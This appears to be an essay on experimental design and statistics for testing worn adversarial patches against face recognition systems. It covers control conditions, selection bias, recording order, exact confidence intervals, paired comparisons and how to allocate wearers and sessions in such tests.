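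A random pattern used as a control can become nearly blank before it reaches the model. If every printed dot has its own random colour and the image is shrunk eightfold in width and height, each pixel averages 64 dots and the contrast falls to about an eighth. A fairer control has blotches as large as those in the optimised pattern. An easy way to make one is to turn the optimised patch upside down, which keeps its colours, contrast and size of detail.

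For impersonation, a patch made for another target makes a good control. Suppose a bare face scores 0.10 against target A, 0.35 with a patch made for A, and 0.22 with a patch made for target B. B's patch accounts for a rise of 0.12, so only 0.13 of the 0.25 rise with A's patch would be specific to A. This control can require no extra filming. Xiao and colleagues filmed one volunteer in frames made for three targets, so they could have scored each recording against all three.

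### The effect within one wearer

Let *s*<sub>ic</sub>(*P*) be the average similarity to a reference for wearer *i* in condition *c* (one combination of light, distance and movement) with item *P* on the face. If *C* is the control and there are *m* conditions, the effect of a dodging patch on this wearer is

$$E_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c}\bigl[s_{ic}(C)-s_{ic}(P)\bigr]$$

The reference here is the wearer's own photograph. For impersonation, the reference is the target's photograph, and the order of subtraction is reversed. The overall test result is the average of *E*<sub>i</sub> over the wearers.

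Subtracting the results of two recordings of the same wearer removes the effect of anything the recordings share, such as a face that is hard for the model to recognize. Komkov and Petiushko reported this kind of difference for their hat stickers.

Their control was the hat without a sticker, so the difference also includes the effect of covering the forehead with paper. They also photographed every wearer with a blank white sticker, but didn't report the scores for those photographs.

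With several controls, the total effect splits into parts:

$$s(\text{bare})-s(\text{optimised})=\underbrace{s(\text{bare})-s(\text{blank})}_{\text{covering}}+\underbrace{s(\text{blank})-s(\text{random})}_{\text{any pattern}}+\underbrace{s(\text{random})-s(\text{optimised})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

*Adversarial Camouflage* reports most of these comparisons for face paint, which has no equivalent of a blank patch. Twenty people posed for photographs with bare faces, with a random pattern and with optimised patterns. The table gives the share of photographs that each model matched to the right person. Its figures for optimised patterns are for the strongest one.

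| Model | Bare | Random | Optimised | Share of the fall that also occurs with random paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (CASIA version) | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% | 20% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% | 19% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% | 31% |
| Average of ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 24% |

So most of the effect came from the choice of pattern. But the study used only one random pattern on real faces, and random patterns vary a lot in how they affect accuracy. In a digital test of 100 of them on FaceNet, accuracy averaged 84.4% with a standard deviation of 10.1 points. Filming three or four random patterns would give a more reliable baseline.

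The share of a patch's effect that a control explains also depends on the model. In digital tests on person detectors, Bagley and colleagues compared random noise with an older optimised patch. Noise produced 10% of the patch's effect on YOLOv2, the model the patch was made for, and 60% of its effect on YOLOv5x, where the patch was much weaker.

### What covering explains

Covering part of a face can be enough to defeat some systems. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) compared photographs that had plain masks drawn on them with the unmasked originals. According to slides by NIST (2020), a light blue mask raised one algorithm's rate of failure to verify people from 0.4% to 2.4%, and another's from 1% to 43%. A dodging patch tested on the second algorithm without a blank control could look effective whatever its pattern.

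Covering part of the face doesn't explain impersonation in the same way. NIST found that wrong matches between different people stayed stable or became slightly rarer with masks. A blank patch is still useful in an impersonation test, but it should have little effect.

The position of the patch also matters. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) cites an experiment in which covering the whole region around the eyes harmed recognition most. Covering the eyes alone harmed it less, and covering the nose much less still. The paper also cites evidence that ordinary thick-framed glasses harm recognition, so an optimised eyeglass frame needs a plain frame of the same thickness as its control.

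Some tests mention a blank control without reporting how often it caused errors. For example, Leonenkova and colleagues, who showed dodging patterns on a phone held near the mouth, note in a picture caption that the person is still correctly detected when the screen is black, white or shows a random pattern. Three older attack methods shown on the same phone succeeded in 24% to 28% of trials, but without counts for these controls, we can't tell how much of that came from having a phone in front of the face.

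### Another person's forehead

The Gaussian Patch study (Kaznacheev et al., September 2025) has unusually informative digital controls. Its program builds a grey forehead pattern from soft-edged elliptical spots, and at each step it keeps the spot that most lowers ArcFace's similarity score. The researchers compared the result with two unoptimised controls, a plain rectangle and a "forehead graft" (a piece of forehead copied from an unrelated person). The table shows the share of same-person pairs that fell below each model's threshold.

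| Model and photographs | Rectangle | Forehead graft | Optimised patch | Patch minus graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 2.3% | 5.7% | 80.7% | 75.0 points |
| FaceNet, LFW | 15.9% | 68.2% | 86.4% | 18.2 points |
| SphereFace, LFW | 29.4% | 58.1% | 98.9% | 40.8 points |
| ArcFace, CelebA | 2.4% | 6.0% | 69.0% | 63.0 points |
| FaceNet, CelebA | 23.8% | 64.3% | 86.9% | 22.6 points |

On ArcFace, the model that guided the optimisation, neither control had much effect, so the pattern clearly caused the failures. On FaceNet, a stranger's forehead alone fooled the model in about two thirds of pairs, so the optimisation added far less than the optimised patch's 86.4% suggests. Much of the apparent transfer to FaceNet may come from a general weakness to altered foreheads.

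These controls have two gaps. Kaznacheev and colleagues list the rectangle as grey in their results but describe it elsewhere as random noise, so it isn't clear whether it tests the effect of covering or of texture. They also don't report how many pairs fail with no patch.

### Pasting the target's features

For impersonation, an even simpler comparison is a patch copied from the target's own face. Xiao and colleagues tested this digitally by pasting the part of the target's face that an eyeglass frame would cover onto the attacker's photograph. They compared it with TAP-MIM, which optimises pixels directly, and with GenAP, the basic version of their image-generator method. The table gives impersonation success on 400 pairs of celebrity photographs, with the source model in brackets.

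| Tested system | Pasted features | TAP-MIM (ArcFace) | GenAP (ArcFace) | GenAP (FaceNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 37.0% | 31.0% | 58.3% | 24.5% |
| Face++ | 24.3% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 12.5% |
| Aliyun | 9.0% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 6.0% |

TAP-MIM's optimised patches did worse on CosFace than cutting and pasting, but without the first column their 31% would look like a moderately successful attack. GenAP did 21 points better than pasting on CosFace when the patches were optimised on ArcFace. With FaceNet as the source model, it did worse than pasting on all three systems, and on ArcFace as well (27.5% against 47.3%). Xiao and colleagues conclude that GenAP significantly outperforms pasting, but this holds for only two of their three source models.

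This baseline would be easy to film: print the target's eye region on the same frames. The researchers' own filmed test didn't include it.

### Subtracting rates or counting survivors

Subtracting the control's success rate can also make a patch look weaker than it is. If a control already defeats the system in 68% of pairs, the optimised patch can add at most 32 percentage points. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) faced this problem in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era*, where they pasted patches onto pictures of people and tested whether eleven models could still locate the person. They used the conditional attack success rate, which excludes every image on which the model fails with a plain grey patch and measures the share of the remaining images on which the optimised patch makes it fail.

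Kaznacheev and colleagues don't say which pairs failed under which patch, but their totals set limits. If a share *g* of pairs fails with the control and a share *a* fails with the optimised patch, then

$$\frac{a-g}{1-g}\;\le\;\text{conditional rate}\;\le\;\min\!\left(1,\frac{a}{1-g}\right)$$

With the graft as the control, the optimised patch defeated FaceNet on LFW in 57% (18.2/31.8) to 100% of the pairs where the graft did not. That is a much better result than one would infer from the 18-point difference, although those pairs make up only a third of the total. For ArcFace the range is 80% to 86%.

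The conditional rate works well in digital tests because a model always gives the same answer to the same image. Recordings of the same person vary, so the result can change even when the patch has no effect. Suppose a system recognises a wearer in 80% of attempts, at random, regardless of which patch is on their forehead. If each attempt with the blank patch is paired with one using the optimised patch, the optimised patch will fail to be recognised as the wearer in 20% of the pairs where the blank patch succeeded, so a useless patch gets a conditional rate of 20%. Recording the blank patch twice reveals the problem, because recognition will also fail in the second recording for 20% of the attempts that succeeded in the first.

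### Ten wearers and no control

Kaznacheev and colleagues scored their 60-second videos of ten wearers by adding ten reference photographs of each wearer to a gallery of other people and counting the frames in which the system matched the wearer to someone else.

| Gallery and light | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, indoors | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| LFW, outdoors | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CelebA, indoors | 66.6% | 99.1% |
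| CelebA, outdoors | 71.6% | 99.4% |

The researchers report no physical control, such as results for the same people bare-faced, with a blank rectangle, or with a printed image of a stranger's forehead.

The FaceNet figures show that the system almost never named the wearers correctly in these recordings, but they don't show why. If FaceNet had misidentified the same people in 10% of indoor frames with a blank patch, the pattern would account for 82 of the 92 points in the first row. At 85%, it would account for seven. The digital graft result makes a high blank-patch error rate plausible. The choice of gallery also affected the results, since changing it from LFW to CelebA raised the indoor rate by seven points on the same footage.

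The evidence that the pattern itself caused the error is stronger for ArcFace, because the digital controls hardly affected that model. However, those controls don't rule out errors caused by poor footage. In the two corridor tests described earlier, ArcFace recognised bare-faced people in only 75% and 48% of frames.

The digital controls also cannot replace physical ones, because the digital test applies a threshold and the physical test searches a gallery. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and a frame scores 0.45 against the wearer's best reference and 0.40 against the closest stranger. The attack succeeds in the digital test because 0.45 is below the threshold, but it fails in the physical test because the wearer is still the best match. With scores of 0.60 and 0.65, it fails in the digital test and succeeds in the physical one. Subtracting the graft's 68.2% from the filmed 92.0% would therefore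 be meaningless.

Filming the controls wouldn't have taken long. Filming ten people in two kinds of light under four conditions (bare, blank, graft and optimised) would have taken 80 one-minute videos, instead of 20 for the patch alone.

### Choosing after seeing the scores

A test with good controls is still unreliable if the researchers choose what to report after seeing the scores. Suppose that a wearer's average similarity varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of five sessions will be about 0.058 better than average by chance. That is nearly as large as PadvFace's 0.061 advantage over AdvHat, which is a real difference between the methods. Picking the best of five prints has the same effect if the prints differ only by chance.

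Leaving out wearers is just as harmful. If a patch has an average effect of 0.10 on ten people, with a standard deviation of 0.10, reporting only the seven largest effects raises the average to about 0.15.

*Adversarial Camouflage* tested 100 random patterns, and the strongest reduced FaceNet's accuracy to 27%. A researcher who published only that pattern would report a powerful attack without having optimised anything. On TransFace, the strongest random pattern still left 97% accuracy, so the effect of selecting the strongest pattern depends on the model.

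Selecting patterns by their results is legitimate if the final test uses new data. *Adversarial Camouflage* chose its patterns on computer-edited photographs, then painted them on 20 people. The strongest pattern lowered average accuracy 62 points more than the random pattern on the edited photographs, and 15 points more on real faces. The gap probably shrank mostly because of the move to real paint, but luck in the original selection could explain some of the change.

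Testing on the images used for optimisation causes a similar bias, as the eyeglass scores of Pautov and colleagues showed. Kaznacheev and colleagues don't say whether they kept their optimisation photographs out of the digital test. They also compared four versions of their method on LFW and used the best version's LFW score as their main result. The same patch did worse on CelebA than on LFW with ArcFace (69.0% against 80.7%) but about equally well with FaceNet, so choosing the version this way probably didn't inflate the results much.

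In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven papers with attacks worn by people and pointed out that an unsuccessful attack may be unpublishable, in which case readers never see it. They also found that researchers often tested on themselves or on friends and colleagues. A researcher who wears their own patch knows which recording should succeed, and may unintentionally hold their head stiller for that one. This is easy to prevent with a forehead sticker if someone else puts it on and the wearer doesn't look in a mirror.

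### A fixed plan and a random order

Before filming, testers can write down the number of wearers, prints and sessions, the controls, the method for choosing frames, the threshold, and the single comparison that will be the main result. They then report every session, including the failures. They should also decide in advance whether to repeat a recording if a sticker falls off, and apply the same rule to the blank sticker. Pilot recordings are useful for finding a better print or position, as long as they are left out of the final average.

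The order of the conditions also matters, because scores can drift during a session. Suppose fading daylight lowers similarity by 0.03 with each recording. If everyone records bare, blank, random and optimised in that order, the optimised patch will score 0.09 below the bare face even if none of the items has any effect. People also get tired or learn to walk more smoothly. Drawing a separate random order for each wearer turns this drift into noise that averages out over many wearers.

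A balanced order is safer with few wearers. For four conditions, four orders can put each condition in each position once, and three of twelve wearers can follow each order. *Adversarial Camouflage* always recorded the bare face first. That makes sense for paint, which can leave traces on the skin, but the researchers also set the models' thresholds from that session, which slightly favours the bare faces. A paper patch leaves little behind, so testers can record the bare face first and last and measure the drift directly.

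## What five, ten or twenty wearers can establish

Most of the worn-patch tests described so far had ten wearers or fewer, and one had 30. Extra frames of the same people can't make up for having few wearers, so a claim about people in general has to be based on one result per wearer. That result might be the outcome of a single attempt, or the difference between the wearer's average similarity with the patch and with a control.

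### Exact intervals for a success rate

Suppose each of *n* wearers makes one attempt and the attack succeeds for *x* of them. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit this result reasonably well. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians call exact, comes straight from the binomial distribution, the one that describes the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. For a 95% interval, the lower limit *p*<sub>L</sub> is the rate at which *x* or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit *p*<sub>U</sub> is the rate at which *x* or fewer would have that probability:

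$$\sum_{j=x}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025$$

If every wearer succeeds, the first sum has only one term, and the upper limit is 100%:

$$p_L^{\,n}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_L=0.025^{1/n}$$

The lower 95% confidence limit on the success rate is 48% for five successes out of five and 69% for ten out of ten. If nobody succeeds, the upper limit *p*<sub>U</sub> satisfies (1 − *p*<sub>U</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.025, which gives 31% for ten failures out of ten.

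| Wearers | None succeed | 40% succeed | 80% succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–52% | 5–85% | 28–99% | 48–100% |
| 10 | 0–31% | 12–74% | 44–97% | 69–100% |
| 20 | 0–17% | 19–64% | 56–94% | 83–100% |

The fabric mask made by Zolfi and colleagues hid 29 of 30 people under their seven-frame rule (interval 83% to 99.9%). In the makeup test by Guetta and colleagues, an alarm triggered by any single frame would have missed 12 of the 20 wearers (interval 36% to 81%).

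Counting frames instead of wearers makes the confidence interval far too narrow. If ten wearers each succeed in all 35 of their frames, treating the frames as 350 independent successes gives a lower limit of 99%, but the correct lower limit for ten wearers is only 69%.

The exact interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, and usually in more than 95% when there are few wearers. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend the Wilson interval instead, adjusted for several comparisons of the same person. Its coverage is close to 95% but can fall below it. For five successes out of five, the Wilson interval has a lower limit of 57%.

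When a test reports the share of successful frames, each wearer's success rate can be treated as one data point. Kaznacheev and colleagues report an indoor result on ArcFace of 63.4 ± 2.1% for ten people, without saying what the ± means. If it is a standard error across wearers, the individual rates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. In the makeup test, bare-face recognition rates had a standard deviation of 16 points across people. If the patch wearers' rates varied that much, the 95% interval for ten wearers would run from about 52% to 75%. The range for one FaceNet result, 99.4 ± 1.2%, extends past 100%. The researchers call the worn test a proof of concept.

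Showing that an attack rarely works takes many more people. Only the upper limit matters for this claim, so testers can put the whole 5% error on that side. To get the limit below 5% when nobody succeeds, they need

$$0.95^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a patch works for fewer than 5% of wearers takes 59 wearers without a single success, or 93 if one succeeds. When none of *n* wearers succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*. Six attempts by each of ten people don't count as 60 wearers, because a patch that fails on someone's face once will probably fail on it again.

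### Possible, or common?

One convincing case shows that an attack is possible. If one person with one patch can repeatedly get past a locked door, the lock has a weakness, however unusual that person's face is. The test still has to rule out luck and show that the patch caused the result.

Suppose one wearer makes eight recordings, four with an optimised dodging patch and four with a blank one. The wearer puts the patch on afresh each time, and the tester draws the order at random. There are 70 ways to choose which four recordings get the optimised patch. If the pattern has no effect, the chance that those four get the four lowest similarity scores is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Such a result would be good evidence that this print lowers this person's score on this model, but almost no evidence about its effect on anyone else's.

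Psychologists have long argued about experiments with so few participants. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends small groups by treating each participant as a separate replication of the experiment, with careful measurement and control. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) proposes running a significance test within each participant, then using the number of positive results to estimate how common the effect is in the population.

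The arithmetic has to allow for false positives. If a share γ of people really show the effect, the within-person test always detects it, and the test gives a false positive for 5% of everyone else, then the expected share of positive results θ is

$$\theta=\gamma+0.05\,(1-\gamma)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\gamma=\frac{\theta-0.05}{0.95}$$

If three of ten wearers test positive, the patch almost certainly works on someone, because three or more false positives would have a probability of about 1% if it affected nobody. But the result gives very little evidence about how common the effect is. The exact interval for θ is 7% to 65%, which makes the interval for γ 2% to 63%.

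A patch can also raise a wearer's similarity to the target identity without the attack succeeding. PadvFace, the forehead sticker of Zheng and colleagues, raised similarity for all ten wearers, but only five reached an illustrative threshold of 0.30. The exact confidence interval for that success rate is 19% to 81%.

### PadvFace and AdvHat on the same ten people

A test with ten wearers can be much better for comparing two patches. Zheng and colleagues tested PadvFace against AdvHat, Komkov and Petiushko's older sticker method, on the same ten people, all with a neutral expression and in normal light. The table shows each wearer's similarity to their own reference in the dodging test, where lower is better for the attacker, and PadvFace's advantage in both tests.

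| Wearer | AdvHat, dodging | PadvFace, dodging | Dodging advantage | Impersonation target | Impersonation advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.04 |
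| 8 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.09 |

A paired *t*-test divides the average difference by its standard error. With average difference *d̄* and standard deviation *s*<sub>d</sub> across *n* wearers,

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n}$$

| | Average advantage | Standard deviation | *t* | *p* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
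| Dodging | 0.070 | 0.048 | 4.6 | 0.001 | 0.035 to 0.105 |
| Impersonation | 0.061 | 0.053 | 3.7 | 0.005 | 0.023 to 0.099 |

Zheng and colleagues report *p* = 0.005 for both impersonation and dodging. Recalculating from the published scores gives the same value for impersonation but a smaller one for dodging. Rounding the scores to two decimals could explain the difference only if nearly every score was rounded in PadvFace's favor. PadvFace beats AdvHat whichever value is correct.

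Ten people are enough here because people differ much more than the two stickers do. Wearer 5 had the highest score with both, 0.60 and 0.51, and wearer 10 had the lowest with both. Across all ten, the two sets of dodging scores have a correlation *r* of about 0.86. The variance of a difference is

$$s_d^2=s_A^2+s_P^2-2r\,s_A s_P$$

where *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>P</sub> are the standard deviations of the AdvHat and PadvFace scores. Here they are 0.093 and 0.083, and the high correlation cancels most of that variation. If ten people had worn AdvHat and ten others PadvFace, with the same scores, *t* would have been only 1.8 and *p* about 0.09. Without pairing, the researchers would have needed about 67 people per sticker to match the precision they got from ten.

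The average advantage stays positive whichever wearer is left out. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistics for grouped data, suggests leaving out each group in turn to see how much the estimate changes. Leaving out each wearer in turn gives an average advantage between 0.059 and 0.078 for dodging and between 0.048 and 0.068 for impersonation. The 0.048 comes from leaving out wearer 1, whose impersonation advantage was by far the largest.

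A simpler check is to count the wearers for whom each method did better. In each test, PadvFace did better for nine wearers and tied for one. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would win all nine untied comparisons by chance about 0.4% of the time.

Converting the scores to successes and failures would have discarded most of this evidence. At the threshold of 0.30, PadvFace impersonation succeeds for five people and AdvHat for two of the same five. Only the three people for whom the outcomes differ help show which sticker is better. PadvFace wins in all three cases, which gives *p* = 0.25, so the difference between the stickers is no longer detectable.

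Pairing can't remove a bias that affects every wearer alike, such as a fixed recording order while the light changes.

### When wearers share a target

In the dodging comparison, each person has one score per sticker, measured against their own photograph. The ten impersonation results are less independent, because wearers 3, 4 and 9 each served as the target twice and every target was also a wearer. If wearer 4's reference photograph suits PadvFace, it can improve two of them, and wearer 4's face also affects a third, in which wearer 4 wears the sticker.

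Wearer 1 impersonated 2, who impersonated 3, who impersonated 4, who impersonated 9, who impersonated 1. The other five people link to this circle, so the ten pairs cannot be divided into groups with nobody in common.

We can estimate how much this might matter. Ten pairs form 45 combinations of two pairs, and 13 of those combinations share a person. If the PadvFace advantages in such combinations have a correlation *c*, and all other combinations are independent, then

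$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{s_d^2}{10}\left(1+\frac{2\times 13}{10}\,c\right)=\frac{s_d^2}{10}\,(1+2.6\,c)$$

A correlation *c* of 0.2 lowers *t* from 3.7 to 3.0, and one of 0.5 lowers it to 2.4, with *p* about 0.04. The second figure is close to the worst case, since *c* would be 0.5 if the advantage depended only on the two people, and equally on each. Testing the average result for each of the seven targets gives a *p* of about 0.03. The advantage is probably real, but a *p* of 0.005 overstates the evidence for it.

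Fogliato and colleagues address the same problem in estimating false accept rates, where each person appears in many comparisons with strangers. The variance of the estimated rate includes a term for comparisons that share a person. As the number of people grows, this term eventually makes up most of the variance, so confidence intervals that omit it contain the true rate less and less often.

### Crossed effects

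Some tests have each wearer try several targets. A crossed-effects model splits the score *s*<sub>ij</sub> for wearer *i* and target *j* into parts:

$$s_{ij}=\mu+w_i+t_j+e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *w*<sub>i</sub> is the wearer's contribution, *t*<sub>j</sub> is the target's, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is whatever remains, including anything peculiar to that combination. If all *n* wearers try all *m* targets, the variance of the overall average is

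$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

An analysis that treats only the wearers as a sample ignores variation between targets, so its result applies only to the targets tested. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, describe this mistake in brain-imaging research, where participants respond to a small set of pictures or words. In their simulations, allowing for moderate differences between stimuli reduced the standardised effect by an average of 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, and by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli.

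Suppose that in a patch test the standard deviation between wearers (σ<sub>w</sub>) and the standard deviation between targets (σ<sub>t</sub>) are both 0.05, and the residual standard deviation (σ<sub>e</sub>) is 0.03. If twenty wearers all try the same three targets, the standard error is 0.031, but ignoring the variation between targets would give 0.012. Raising the number of wearers to 100 lowers the true standard error only to 0.029, because there are still three targets.

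Giving each of the 20 wearers a different target lowers the standard error to 0.017 and requires only 20 combinations of wearer and target instead of 60. It also simplifies the analysis, because Westfall and colleagues point out that a model that treats only participants as a sample is correct when every participant gets a unique set of stimuli. The targets should also be people who don't wear a patch in the test.

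Fitting a crossed model is unreliable with few people, because the software has to estimate the variation between wearers and the variation between targets from only a handful of each. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) reports simulations of plants growing on two to eight mountains. When there were few mountains, the software often estimated the variation between them as exactly zero. In those cases, tests of the average effect gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

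The researchers recommend at least eight groups, and the rules of thumb they cite range from five to 50 depending on the field. In their simulations, estimates of the average effect were more reliable than they had expected, even with few groups. The PadvFace data don't allow a proper crossed model. Each person wore a sticker for only one target, so the model can't separate the wearer's contribution from the remaining variation.

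### The cluster bootstrap with few wearers

Researchers often use a cluster bootstrap for data with many frames per person. A program draws wearers at random with replacement, keeps all the frames of each wearer it draws, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these results serves as the confidence interval. Drawing whole wearers is much better than drawing frames, but the method assumes that the people in the test represent the full variety of the population, which five people can't do.

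When all five wearers succeed, every group redrawn by the bootstrap also has a success rate of 100%, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the exact lower limit is 48%. The bootstrap interval for average similarity is also too narrow, because it underestimates the variance by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n* and doesn't allow for the error in estimating that variance from a few people. If the wearers' averages follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true value roughly 85% of the time with five wearers, 90% with ten and 93% with twenty.

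*Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* suggests about 24 clusters per treatment group as the minimum for considering the bootstrap. Its clusters are groups of patients, but many frames from one wearer present the same problem. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, no number of clusters is safe in general, because the standard methods it examines can work fairly well with 20 under favourable conditions and can fail with 200 otherwise.

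A *t*-test on one average per wearer is usually the better choice for a small test. It widens the confidence interval to allow for the small number of people, and anyone can check it using a published table. McNabb and Murayama write in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* that such simple methods are often just as effective as more complex models. With very few wearers, the test depends on their averages being roughly normally distributed.

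### One print, one run, one room

Wearers aren't the only thing a test samples. The optimisation might have produced a different pattern from another random start, and a second print of the same file might have come out darker. The test also took place in one room, with one lamp and one camera. If everyone shares one of these, its effect doesn't average out, however many people take part. With *n* wearers in one setting, the variance of the average advantage over all settings of interest is

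$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{wearer}}^2}{n}+\sigma_{\text{setting}}^2$$

The test gives no estimate of the second term. The standard error of PadvFace's dodging advantage is 0.015. If the advantage also varied between combinations of room, camera and printer with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error for a new combination would be 0.034, and *t* would fall from 4.6 to 2.1. The value of 0.03 is invented, and estimating the real one would require a test in several settings. Fogliato and colleagues mention a related problem with mugshots. Those taken on the same day may share a camera, background and lighting, which makes the results for different people less independent than the formula assumes.

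The number of patches tested in a study with ten wearers depends on its design. Zheng and colleagues optimised a separate sticker for each wearer, so their dodging test covers ten optimisation runs per method. The variation between wearers therefore includes the variation between runs, and the *t*-test takes it into account. However, they printed all the stickers on one model of printer and took all the photographs with one model of phone.

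Kaznacheev and colleagues wanted a universal patch, one that would work on anyone, and all ten of their wearers apparently wore the same pattern. Their result therefore applies to that pattern, and another run of their method might produce a better or worse one. The digital tests suggest this could matter. The program normally restarts from a blank patch several times and keeps the best result. Without restarts, the success rate on ArcFace fell from 80.7% to 58.0%, which the researchers attribute to searches getting stuck on poor patterns. They averaged five separate runs in another digital test, but that doesn't show how much patches from different runs would vary when worn. A better test of a universal patch would use five patches from separate runs, each worn by two or more people.

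Leonenkova and colleagues did vary the patch. They made five patches for each of their five volunteers with every method and tested each patch five times. For one method, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{volunteer}}^2}{5}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{patch}}^2}{25}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2}{125}$$

This averages out bad luck with a single patch much better than using one patch per person would, but the first term is still divided by five. The study's best method succeeded in 70 of 125 trials (56%). If the trials were independent, the exact confidence interval would be about 47% to 65%.

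The paper reports a total of 70 successes but doesn't give results for each volunteer. The five volunteers could have had 5, 10, 15, 20 and 20 successes out of 25, and a *t*-interval on those five rates runs from 24% to 88%. If instead each had succeeded in 14 trials, there would be little sign of differences between people. A small study should publish each person's result because such different outcomes can give the same total.

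Some of this variation takes little extra work to include. Two different cameras can record the same session side by side, and each wearer can have a fresh print. Moving to a second room takes longer but also changes the light and background. If half the wearers use each room, the tester can see whether the results look very different between the two, but two rooms are too few to estimate how much results vary across rooms in general.

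### Who the wearers are

Every interval above assumes that the wearers are a random sample of the people the claim is about. Most tests use whoever is available, often the researchers and their colleagues. *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* discusses the same weakness in psychology, where many studies rely on undergraduates. It cites an argument that even small departures from random sampling can greatly affect a statistical analysis.

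Testing a patch only on wearers chosen for convenience could give misleading results. Ten young adults with short hair may all have plenty of room for a forehead sticker. On other wearers, a fringe, a lower forehead or glasses could change its position or cover part of it.

*Adversarial Camouflage* recruited its 20 participants for diversity and describes them as Caucasian, African, South Asian and East Asian. This makes its average less dependent on one kind of face, but it doesn't provide a reliable result for each group. If the groups were equal in size, each would have five people, and five successes out of five would still leave a lower limit of 48% on the group's success rate.

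Comparisons between groups are harder still. Suppose a patch works on all five members of one group and two of the five in another. An exact test gives *p* = 0.17, so a difference between 100% and 40% could easily be chance. With the same rates in groups of twenty, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but four such groups would require 80 people.

Before recruiting, a tester can write down whom the result should apply to, such as adult employees who use a particular entrance. Inviting people at random from a staff list is better than asking for volunteers, who may share an interest in the project. If random selection isn't practical, the tester can at least recruit across the characteristics most likely to affect how well the patch works and report how many people declined. If the report also lists each wearer's characteristics, such as glasses, readers can check whether these might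 explain why two of ten wearers got very different results from the rest.

### Spending a filming budget

More measurements per person are sometimes a good substitute for more people. *Power contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2019) shows when this works by separating the variation between people (standard deviation σ<sub>b</sub>) from the variation between measurements of the same person (σ<sub>w</sub>), as with frame scores. In one reaction-time experiment, σ<sub>w</sub> was 151 milliseconds and σ<sub>b</sub> only 41, so a study could achieve high power (a good chance of detecting the effect) with more than 20 people and fewer than ten trials each, or with eight people and more than 50 trials each. Averaging *k* measurements per person reduces the within-person variance to σ<sub>w</sub>²/*k*. Further measurements are almost useless once that is small compared with σ<sub>b</sub>²,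 which happens quickly with video frames.

Suppose a tester has 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to compare two patches. Recruiting each wearer, making their patches and fitting them takes 100 minutes. Each pair of one-minute sessions, one with each patch, takes another 10 minutes, including the time to put both patches on afresh. Suppose also that the true advantage of one patch varies between wearers with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the measured advantage varies by another 0.05 between pairs of sessions with the same wearer. The figure for variation between wearers is close to the spread in the PadvFace data, but the figure for variation between pairs of sessions is a guess that a pilot test should replace.

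| Plan | Wearers | Pairs of sessions each | Standard error | Margin of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many repeats, few people | 5 | 38 | 0.023 | ±0.063 |
| Very long recordings | 10 | 1 | 0.022 | ±0.051 |
| Many repeats | 10 | 14 | 0.016 | ±0.037 |
| No repeats | 21 | 1 | 0.015 | ±0.032 |
| A few repeats | 20 | 2 | 0.014 | ±0.029 |

The second plan adds 130 minutes of footage, more than 200,000 frames, for each of its ten wearers. If frames within a session vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the first minute carries only as much information as 20 independent frames, the extra footage lowers the standard error by only about 0.4%. Using the same time to reapply the patches and film again lowers it from 0.022 to 0.016. Doubling the number of wearers to 20 and filming each twice lowers it further.

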